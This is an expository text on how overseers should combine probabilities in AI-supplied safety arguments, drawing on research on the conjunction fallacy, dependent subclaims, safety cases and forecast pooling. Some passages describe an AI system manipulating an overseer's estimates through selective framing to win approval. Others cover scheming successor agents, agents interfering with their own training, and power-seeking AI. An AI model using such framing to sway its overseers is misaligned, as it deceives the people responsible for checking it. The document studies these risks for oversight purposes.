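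The word "probable" is a third possible source of confusion, since it can also mean "plausible". To avoid this ambiguity, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on sequences of die rolls. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and a student would win $25 if the chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter is the better bet. But the longer one has a higher share of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

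Researchers continued to dispute how people interpret "and", which can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. For example, "friends and colleagues" usually includes colleagues who are not friends. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the conjunction effect would disappear with a less ambiguous wording. Kahneman disagreed. The two ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter and published mixed results in 2001.

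Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 participants. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description, and did the same for James, a college dropout from a Bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts.

| Description | Average for Linda | Average for James |
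|---|---|---|
| Unlikely group | Bank tellers: 9.9 | Republicans: 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| Likely group | Feminists: 58.4 | Artists: 36.2 |

The wording "bank tellers and are feminists" can hardly include bank tellers who are not feminists, but people gave it about the same estimate as the looser wording. Ambiguity therefore does not explain the result for Linda. The James story produced no conjunction effect, so the effect depends heavily on the story.

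These experiments show that the fallacy occurs, but not how common it is. Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed their problems to produce it. Its causes are also unsettled. Costello and Watts argue that random error may account for some cases, and *The conjunction fallacy in perception* (Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, 2026) still describes the fallacy's cognitive roots as unclear.

### Judging a story and combining given numbers

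An overseer given three probabilities has a different task from participants in the Linda problem. Those participants weren't told how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller or a feminist, so they had to form an impression, and her description pushed them towards the wrong one. In the software argument, the AI system has already supplied the probabilities, and the overseer only has to choose the right operation and carry it out.

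The standard of success also differs, because the conjunction rule only sets an upper limit. An overseer who put the probability that the update is safe at 0.78 would obey the rule, since the limit is 0.80. But the estimate would be about 17 percentage points too high, and the overseer would approve an update that they should reject. People who never commit the conjunction fallacy may still combine probabilities badly.

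The causes of error probably differ as well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner trying to improve on his best mile, and 48% thought the combination of a fast second half and a finish in under four minutes was more likely than either event. Averaging cannot explain this, because an average always lies between its inputs. But Tversky and Kahneman suspected that averaging does explain some conjunction errors, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers, as an overseer does.

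Having an estimate for each part seems to help people avoid the fallacy. In another problem, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students. When the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. But an answer below the upper limit avoids the fallacy even if it is far from correct.

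### What people do with numbers they are given

Courts face much the same problem as overseers. In an American civil case, the plaintiff (the person suing) usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A claim normally has several elements, and the plaintiff has to prove each one to the same standard. If two independent elements each have a probability of 60%, both meet that standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars disagree about who should win in such a case. In a University of Chicago dissertation, *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, Irvine (2024) tested what ordinary people do.

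In the third of four studies, 251 people recruited online considered a case in which a house buyer sued the seller for fraud. The buyer had to prove that the seller had knowingly made a false statement about something important, and that relying on it had caused the buyer's losses. Participants read an explanation of independence and learned that these two elements were independent. They then saw 12 versions of the case with different probabilities, such as 60% for the first element and 70% for the second. For each version, they estimated the probability that the buyer had proved the whole case, then said who should win.

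Irvine compared each person's estimates with six simple strategies: averaging the two numbers, multiplying them, or using only the first, the second, the higher or the lower. For example, if the elements are 60% and 70%, an answer of 64% is 1 point from the average (65%) and 22 points from the product (42%). Irvine calculated each person's average distance from each strategy over the 12 cases and assigned the person to the closest one. Irvine classified anyone more than 10 points from every strategy as random.

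| Closest strategy | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 139 | 55% |
| Product | 21 | 8% |
| Lower of the two | 20 | 8% |
| First element only | 16 | 6% |
| Higher of the two | 8 | 3% |
| Second element only | 2 | 1% |
| Random | 45 | 18% |

The people in the averaging group followed that strategy closely. Their answers were about 3 points from the exact average, so they were not just guessing a number in the middle.

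The next table gives some of the individual cases, for the 130 people who took a short probability tutorial before they began.

| Elements | Product | Average | Mean estimate | Ruled for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 8% | 30% | 28.1% | 12% |
| 70% and 40% | 28% | 55% | 51.8% | 65% |
| 60% and 60% | 36% | 60% | 57.5% | 78% |
| 60% and 70% | 42% | 65% | 61.6% | 76% |
| 80% and 60% | 48% | 70% | 68.4% | 85% |
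| 70% and 70% | 49% | 70% | 67.3% | 80% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 86.6% | 93% |

In four of the 12 cases, both elements had probabilities above 50%, but the product of those probabilities was below 50%. Of the 251 participants, 68% ruled for the buyer in all four cases and 9% ruled against the buyer in all four.

These verdicts are not clearly wrong. Under the instructions, the buyer had to prove each element and also the whole case, and Irvine accepts that this left room for either verdict. The probability estimates are better evidence, because participants knew that the elements were independent, so only multiplication gives the right number. The estimates also seem to have guided the verdicts, which agreed with participants' own estimates in an average of 11.2 of the 12 cases.

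The case with elements of 70% and 40% is more troubling for oversight. The second element fell short of the standard the instructions required, so the buyer should have lost on any reading. But the average is 55%, and 65% of the tutorial group ruled for the buyer, letting the strong element make up for the failed one. An overseer who did this with a safety argument could approve a system even though a necessary subclaim was probably false.

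### Longer arguments

If people multiplied the probabilities of a claim's elements, they would be less confident in a claim with more elements. Irvine's first study tested this on 766 people, who read a detailed account of a dispute about faulty plumbing in a house. Some had to consider two elements and others four. They judged the probability of each element themselves and the probability that the buyer had proved the whole case.

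Participants gave the whole case an average probability of 66% when it had two elements and 68% when it had four. The products of their own estimates for the elements averaged 61% with two and 48% with four. A smaller drop would be justified if the elements were related, but participants' confidence in the whole case did not drop at all. Those who read a version with strong evidence gave the whole case 82% on average, against 53% for those who read a weak version, so the participants were not simply careless.

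In other settings too, people overestimate the probability of a conjunction relative to their own estimates for its parts. Irvine describes a 1978 experiment in which Norwegian law students considered a cigarette lighter that the police had found in a stolen car. The students estimated the probability that the lighter belonged to the defendant, that the defendant had left it there, and that both were true. They generally put the conjunction higher than their estimates for its parts implied. Some averaged the two estimates, while others gave extra weight to the higher or the lower one. Beyth-Marom likewise found in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimates.

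Insensitivity to an argument's length is most dangerous in the arguments that overseers most need to check, because a difficult conclusion in a debate or a safety case may depend on dozens of subclaims. An overseer who judges the whole argument by the typical quality of its steps will be about as confident in a chain of twenty steps as in a chain of three.

### Tutorials, instructions and rewards

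A little practice made multiplication more common. The tutorial in the third study explained what a probability is and asked some practice questions, but did not state the multiplication rule. One question had the same structure as the court cases. In it, a boy can go out only if both parents agree, and there is a 60% chance that his mother will agree and an 80% chance that his father will. Of the 130 people who took the tutorial before the cases, 16 (12%) multiplied, compared with 5 of the 121 (4%) who took it afterwards. The share of people whose answers counted as random was also lower among those who took the tutorial first (13%, compared with 23%).

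But most people who had just answered the question about the boy still did not multiply in the court cases. The tutorial also made no clear difference to verdicts. Of those who took it first, 66% ruled for the buyer in all four cases where the product was below 50%, compared with 69% of the others. Teaching the rule explicitly might have a larger effect, but this study did not test that.

Describing the probabilities in words did not help. In a fourth study with 399 people, Irvine replaced the percentages with terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One group of 124 first turned these terms into their own numbers. Seventy-five then averaged the numbers, and 6 multiplied them.

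Another group decided whether the buyer had proved each element, yes or no, before judging the whole case, much as an overseer might accept or reject each step on a checklist. In a case where one element was "very unlikely" and the other "somewhat likely", 36% of this group ruled for the buyer, compared with 22% of people who had not judged the elements separately. Of the 50 people in the yes/no group who ruled for the buyer, 23 had just marked at least one element as unproved. A checklist needs a firm rule that the conclusion fails if any step is rejected, because people do not reliably apply that rule unprompted.

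Paying people for correct answers improves their accuracy slightly. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants in total. On average, 45% of answers were correct without payment and 55% with it. Larger payments did not work better than smaller ones.

Rewards can push people towards the wrong method. In *Choosing Poorly*, Tripp, Sanborn and colleagues asked people to estimate the probabilities of conjunctions and disjunctions repeatedly, and worked out which rule each person used on each trial. Without a reward, most people seemed to pick a rule at random each time, and the correct rule was the most common choice. When rewarded for using their single best strategy, people became more likely to average the probabilities, which is incorrect. The researchers conclude that people do not understand their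 own strategies well.

These results are consistent with each other if rewards increase people's effort but not their knowledge of the right method. Extra effort may be enough for people to notice that one group contains the other in the Linda problem, but in a calculation it may lead them to apply a wrong rule more consistently.

The finding that the correct rule was the most common is harder to reconcile with Irvine's results. Irvine's method could miss some multiplication if people often switched between rules. In the 12 court cases, the average and the product differ by a mean of about 22 points. Someone who used each rule half the time would typically be about 11 points from both and would count as random. But only 45 people were in the random group, and the 139 averagers were too close to the exact average to have switched often. The two experiments therefore conflict on how often people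 multiply without a reward.

### Claims joined by "or"

Averaging causes the opposite error when a conclusion needs only one of several claims to be true. Suppose an AI system argues that an attack will fail because at least one of three independent safeguards will stop it, and gives the safeguards probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 of doing so. The attack succeeds only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.12, so the probability that it fails is 0.88. An overseer who averages the three numbers gets 0.50 and rejects a strong argument.

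Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, studied people's choices between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. The choices suggested that people overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their judgements stayed too close to the probability of each event in the series.

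Such errors are easy to make with a long series of events. If each of seven independent steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 48%. Equivalently, each step has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is 52%. Someone whose estimate stays close to the single-event figures will overestimate the chance of complete success and underestimate the chance of at least one failure.

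An overseer therefore cannot avoid the problem by asking about risks instead of safety. In the software argument, the three risks are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The probability that at least one problem occurs is 1 − 0.612 = 0.388, but the average risk is only 0.15. That is lower than the 0.20 risk of breaking other programs, and a disjunction cannot be less probable than any of its parts. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often make this kind of error. The pattern of answers again fitted averaging, and the errors did not occur because participants took "A or B" to exclude both.

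Adding the risks gives a quick check, here 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.45. The true risk cannot be higher than this sum, because adding counts any update with two problems twice. When the individual risks are small and the problems are independent, the sum is also close to the exact answer. Averaging divides the sum by the number of subclaims, so with ten subclaims it can make the risk look nearly ten times too small.

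### From jurors to overseers

In Irvine's third study, the experimenters supplied the probabilities, not an AI system. Applying its results to overseers therefore relies on an analogy between two situations that differ in several ways.

Some of the differences suggest that overseers would do better. The participants were members of the public who received $2.60 whatever they answered. An overseer may have training, a calculator and more reason to be careful. The legal setting may also have encouraged people to consider each element separately, because courts often tell jurors to do so, whereas an overseer with a threshold for the conclusion has a clearer instruction.

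Other differences suggest that overseers would do worse. The participants combined only two numbers and knew that the elements were independent. Real arguments have more subclaims, which makes the error from averaging larger, and the subclaims are seldom guaranteed to be independent. Real arguments also come with a written case for the conclusion. A fluent explanation of how the steps fit together could make the whole seem likelier than its parts, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters, and overseers may also be tempted to average the numbers.

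Irvine told participants what the probabilities were, but overseers may also doubt the numbers they are given. Doubt could hide the averaging error without correcting it. An overseer who averages the software subclaims to 0.85 and then subtracts 0.20 out of general distrust arrives at 0.65 and rightly rejects the update. The same overseer would also lower a single, well-supported claim from 0.85 to 0.65 and reject it. With ten subclaims at 0.95 each, the overseer would arrive at 0.75 and approve a conclusion whose probability is only 0.60.

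## Allowing for subclaims that depend on each other or are missing

The figure of 0.612 for the software update is correct only if the three subclaims are independent. Without that assumption, probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 are compatible with any combined probability from 0.55 to 0.80. The threshold of 0.70 lies inside that range, so an overseer who has only these three numbers cannot tell whether to approve the update.

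### The limits on a conjunction

Among 1,000 such updates, about 100 open a security hole, 200 break other programs and 150 damage stored data. The number of unsafe updates depends on how much these groups overlap.

| Overlap between the problems | Unsafe updates | Probability that an update is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None: no update has two problems | 100 + 200 + 150 = 450 | 0.55 |
| As much as independence predicts | 388 | 0.612 |
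| Complete: every faulty update is among the 200 that break programs | 200 | 0.80 |

The number cannot exceed 450, the sum of the separate risks. It also cannot fall below 200 because, by the conjunction rule, the conclusion is no more probable than its least probable subclaim. With n subclaims, the conclusion's probability is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Here the lower limit is 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 − 2 = 0.55.

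The range of possible probabilities that all the subclaims are true narrows as each one approaches certainty. With ten subclaims at 0.90, it runs from 0 to 0.90, but with ten at 0.99, it runs only from 0.90 to 0.99. An overseer who knows nothing about how the subclaims are related can still approve an update safely if the lower limit meets the threshold. For a threshold of 0.70, the subclaims' individual probabilities of being false must add up to no more than 0.30. This cautious rule will reject many updates that are good enough.

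Trade-offs push the answer towards the lower limit. Suppose a strict security fix closes a hole but stops older programs from working. Updates with the fix tend to break older programs, and updates without it tend to leave the hole open, so few updates have both problems and more have at least one than if the problems were independent. Shared causes usually push the answer up.

### One test suite behind three subclaims

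Suppose the AI system drew all three probabilities from one suite of automated tests, which has a 0.9 probability of being reliable. The subclaims are very likely to be true if the suite is reliable, and probably not true if it is unreliable.

| | Suite reliable (0.9) | Suite unreliable (0.1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security hole | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Breaks no other programs | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
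| Leaves stored data intact | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.760 | 0.017 | 0.686 |

Each subclaim's overall probability is unchanged. For example, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. Once the overseer knows whether the suite is reliable, the subclaims are independent, so multiplying down each column is correct. The conclusion's probability is then 0.9 × 0.760 + 0.1 × 0.017, or about 0.686. This is higher than 0.612 because the failures cluster in the few cases where the suite is unreliable.

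The overseer should still reject the update, though only just. But they now know to investigate whether the suite is reliable. If it is found to be reliable, the probability rises to 0.76 and the update passes, and if not, the probability falls to about 0.02.

### What to ask the AI system for

An overseer who doesn't know about the test suite can get the right answer by asking for conditional probabilities. The overseer asks for the probability that the update opens no security hole, then the probability that it breaks no other programs *if* it opens no security hole, then the probability that it leaves the data intact *if* both of those are true. In this example, the correct answers are 0.90, 0.835 and 0.913, and their product is again 0.686.

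This takes only one number per subclaim, but the later numbers are hard to estimate because each requires supposing that every earlier subclaim is true. It is often easier to look for a single assumption, data source or method that would undermine several subclaims if it were wrong. The AI system can then estimate the probability that the assumption is true, and the probability of each subclaim both if it is true and if it is false. For ten subclaims and one shared assumption, this takes 21 numbers, whereas a complete description of how ten subclaims could depend on one another takes 1,023.

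Asking about the subclaims two at a time can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and consider three claims: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Each claim has a probability of 0.5, and any two of them are independent. But if both coins land heads, they must match, so the probability that all three claims are true is 0.25, twice the 0.125 that multiplying their probabilities gives.

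### When one safeguard is enough

Shared causes have the opposite effect on arguments that need only one of several claims to be true. If the three safeguards in the earlier example fail independently, the probability that at least one stops an attack is 0.88. If every attack that gets past the best safeguard also gets past the others, the probability is only 0.60, the same as for the best safeguard alone.

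*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that has a 0.01 probability of failing with several that each have a 0.1 probability of failing. If ten such techniques fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion. But if one weakness defeats them all, that probability is 0.1, ten times as high as for the single technique.

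Software engineers have long known that such independence is hard to get. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models.

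When subclaims share a cause, an overseer who assumes they are independent will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that every requirement in a chain is met and overestimate the chance that at least one of several backups works.

### Long chains that come out too low

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% probability, for a combined probability of 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

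The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. He identified three faults that usually cause it.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make an outcome look too unlikely for three reasons. First, people fail to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Second, people ignore other routes to the outcome. Third, they prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make a claim look improbable by listing enough stages.

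Small understatements compound quickly. If ten steps each have a conditional probability of 0.95, an overseer who cautiously lowers each to 0.90 gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.35 instead of 0.60. Overlooking other ways the conclusion could be true can matter as much. If there is a 0.60 probability that every step of an argument is true, and a 0.25 probability that the conclusion is true when some step fails, the conclusion's probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

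*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that such arguments may be especially persuasive to people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy. An overseer who has just learned to multiply probabilities instead of averaging them is in that position.

Yudkowsky's other example was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that every figure in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps, and that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely as the main one. He conceded that an early version of the estimate had so many categories of "other" failure that together they received 75%.

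Kaufman also defended the method itself. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and they do better this way than by guessing the total. That is good evidence that multiplying stages can work, but businesses don't have to guess the conditional probabilities, which is the hard part, because they can count how many people who reached one step went on to the next. Such counts seldom exist for the steps of an AI system's argument about a new situation.

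### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

The same disagreement arose over a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the risk by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares thought this was much too low and gave his own rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

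| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced, strategically aware AI planners becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
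| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. The product is then about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, almost regardless of the subject. Soares's own answers showed a milder form of this effect, multiplying to 69% with six premises and 77% on a three-premise version of the same argument. Soares took this as a sign that the later figures had not been raised enough.

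Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do require many separate things to happen. One example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is to divide an argument into exactly as many premises as the conclusion has separate requirements. If one underlying factor drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. In Silver's case, that premise might have been "Trump is a really effective campaigner". The test suite is such a factor in the software example.

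They also disagreed about which side's case had many requirements. Carlsmith had restated the argument in positive terms, but in that version humanity survives if *any* premise fails, which favours survival. Soares wanted a version in which survival also has several requirements: enough time to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this assumes humanity needs all three, when it might survive without one of them.

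The number of steps accounts for little of the gap between the two estimates. Shortening the argument moved Soares's result by 8 percentage points and left Carlsmith's at about 5%, although Carlsmith had tried to keep the two versions consistent. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about the premises, especially how hard it is to build safe systems. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. An overseer can apply a test from this exchange by asking for the strongest step-by-step case for the opposite conclusion and checking whether the two results can both be right.

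### How splitting a claim changes its judged probability

The way someone divides a claim also affects the probabilities that people give to the pieces. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of support, and the judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total:

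judged probability of H against A = support for H / (support for H + support for A).

A more detailed description usually brings more support to mind. Suppose "the update causes a problem" has a support of 2 and "the update works" has 8, so the judged risk is 2/10 = 0.20. If security holes, broken programs and lost data are mentioned separately, they might have supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The total support for a problem is then 4, and the judged risk rises to 4/12 = 0.33, although nobody has learned anything new.

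In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Splitting the alternative hypothesis instead lowers the judged probability of the original one.

The theory implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its opposite sum to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. An overseer can therefore expect the wording to affect probability estimates, but cannot correct for it with a fixed formula.

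Missing subclaims have an even larger effect. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. With the full tree, people gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches, such as faults in the ignition. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so this group should have given it 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0%. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important.

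An arguer can use these effects to sway an overseer without stating a false probability. An AI system that wants approval can describe the risks in one vague phrase and the benefits in detail. It can also list only the requirements it can show are met, knowing that the overseer will allow too little for those it leaves out. A system arguing against approval can list every conceivable failure, or divide one requirement into six and invite a cautious figure for each.

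In the software argument, the overseer also needs to check the claim that the update is safe if and only if the three subclaims are true. If safety also requires that the update comes from its genuine publisher, and this has a 0.95 probability of being true, independent of the other subclaims, the probability that the update is safe falls from 0.686 to about 0.65. Past cases are a better guide to omissions than intuition, so the overseer can check what share of earlier unsafe updates failed for a reason that was not on the list. The overseer can also have the system estimate the same probability using two different sets of subclaims. If the two estimates differ widely, the choice of subclaims is affecting the answer.

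### Confidence in AI safety cases

Developers who attach probabilities to safety cases face all of these problems. Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of their case about cyberattacks. Its claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The fragment has seven components, counting supporting claims such as that the evidence is trustworthy.

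With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is about 0.17. The lower limit, which Barrett and colleagues calculate by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1, is 0. For this fragment alone to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3% by either method. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, particularly about future events. They describe the lower limit as depending on independence, but it holds however the components are related.

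The product may be too low here because the three stages share a budget, staff and research findings, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The conclusion can also hold when one stage is slow, since a developer who takes two days to detect an attack can still meet the seven-day limit by revising the safety case faster. Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the result, even if the author added it to make the reasoning clearer. Barrett and colleagues' method lets assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, but this makes the result more subjective and harder to reproduce.

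Even so, the calculation can show where further work would help most. In the example, settling a doubt about how quickly the developer detects attacks raises the product from 0.17 to 0.25, but settling a doubt about the shutdown raises it only to 0.20.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. The method divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which shows differences that a single probability would not show. For example, a claim with 8 observations for it and none against has an expected probability of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.20. A claim with 89 for and 9 against has the same expected probability, but its uncertainty is 0.02.

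For each step, the author must also say how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and how likely if it is false. The second figure accounts for other ways the conclusion could be true, which simple multiplication leaves out. When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, the method adds them up if they come from separate sources and averages them if they overlap. Someone still has to decide which applies, and a wrong decision will distort the probability of the argument's top-level claim.

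That decision requires an overseer who understands the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-written safety cases can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose that decision-makers record what they do not understand and show that they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the case. They have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

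### Ten papers with one assumption

Dependence may be hardest to detect when AI systems produce the evidence as well as the argument. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound.

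In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If overseers treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the new agent is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent results multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is about fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

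Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers who share blind spots, and common research methods. Some links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve whole groups of papers in which no two seem related, as with the coins. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes wrong at the same time.

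Bowkis and colleagues argue that no scalable oversight method yet has a satisfactory way to combine the answers to the easier questions when those answers are probabilities that depend on one another. An overseer could rely on a few key papers, which would have simpler links between them, but would then have to trust whichever agent picked them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new papers that capture the findings of the whole collection. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Its success would measure how much the new papers had preserved.

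## Pooling several AI estimates of the same claim

An overseer who doubts one AI system's estimate can ask a second system about the same claim. Suppose two systems each estimate a 0.70 probability that a software update is safe. Half of all such updates are safe, so each system started from 0.50 and raised its estimate after looking at the evidence.

Suppose two AI systems each start with a probability of 0.50 for a claim and raise it to 0.70 after reading their evidence. If both read the same test report and interpreted it in the same way, the second estimate adds nothing, and the pooled probability should be 0.70. If they read entirely separate evidence, and the two pieces are independent, it should be about 0.845. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they move the odds from even to 49 to 9, which is a probability of 49/58.

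Many cases fall in between. Suppose that half of each system's evidence, measured in log-odds, comes from a report that both have read. The overseer should count that shared half once and add the two private halves, for a total of 1.5 times one system's evidence. The odds are then (7/3)^1.5, or about 3.56, and the probability is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.80, the overseer should approve the update only if at least about 64% of each system's evidence is separate from the other's. The overseer cannot tell whether it is from the two estimates alone.

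The combined estimate also depends on the starting probability. If 90% of such updates were safe, an estimate of 0.70 would count against safety, because the system's evidence would have lowered the odds from 9:1 to 7:3. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would lower the probability to 0.38, far below either estimate.

### Linear, logarithmic and extremised pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

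p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights can be equal, or the overseer can give more weight to systems with better records or more coherent answers. A logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. This is the same as raising each system's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

pooled odds = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × …

Neither rule can turn two estimates of 0.70 into 0.845, because an average never exceeds its highest input. Forecasting researchers therefore often extremise the pooled figure, which means pushing it away from 0.50 and towards 0 or 1:

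extremised p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The exponent a multiplies the log-odds. With a = 1 the pooled estimate doesn't change, and with a = 2 a pooled 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. For systems that agree and started from 0.50, a is the number of independent estimates that the pool is equivalent to. For two such systems, a is 2 if their evidence is separate, 1.5 if they share half of it, and 1 if they share all of it.

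| Rule (equal weights) | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.95 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool, extremised with a = 2 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised with a = 2 | 0.845 | 0.94 |

The pooling rules give different results when the systems disagree. The logarithmic pool moves towards the more extreme estimate. This helps if the system that gave 0.95 had strong evidence, but does harm if it was overconfident. If a system rounds 0.999 up to 1, the logarithmic pool becomes 1 unless another system reports exactly 0. A linear pool of 1 and 0.45, by contrast, is 0.725.

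### What forecasting research found

Simple averages of human probability forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues identify two causes in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

Averaging probabilities can give a biased result, partly because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If the best available estimate is 0.99, errors can raise a forecast by at most 0.01 but can lower it by much more, so the average comes out too low. Suppose the best estimate is 0.90 and two forecasters misjudge the odds by a factor of three in opposite directions. They report 0.96 and 0.75, which average to 0.86. Averaging their log-odds gives the correct 0.90. The median of a large group also avoids this problem if errors in each direction are equally common.

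The other cause is that forecasters know they lack information, so they give less extreme estimates. Someone who says 0.60 may mean that an event looks likely from the little evidence they have seen. If many people say 0.60 for different reasons, a person who knew all their reasons could be much more confident. Even if each forecaster is well calibrated, the average is less extreme than the group's combined information justifies. This affects the median and the average log-odds as much as the simple average.

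Baron and colleagues tested extremising on forecasts of international events, from a study that had nearly 2,000 forecasters in its first year. They divided the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and found the exponent that gave each group the lowest Brier score, a measure of squared error.

| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best exponent a | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
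| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
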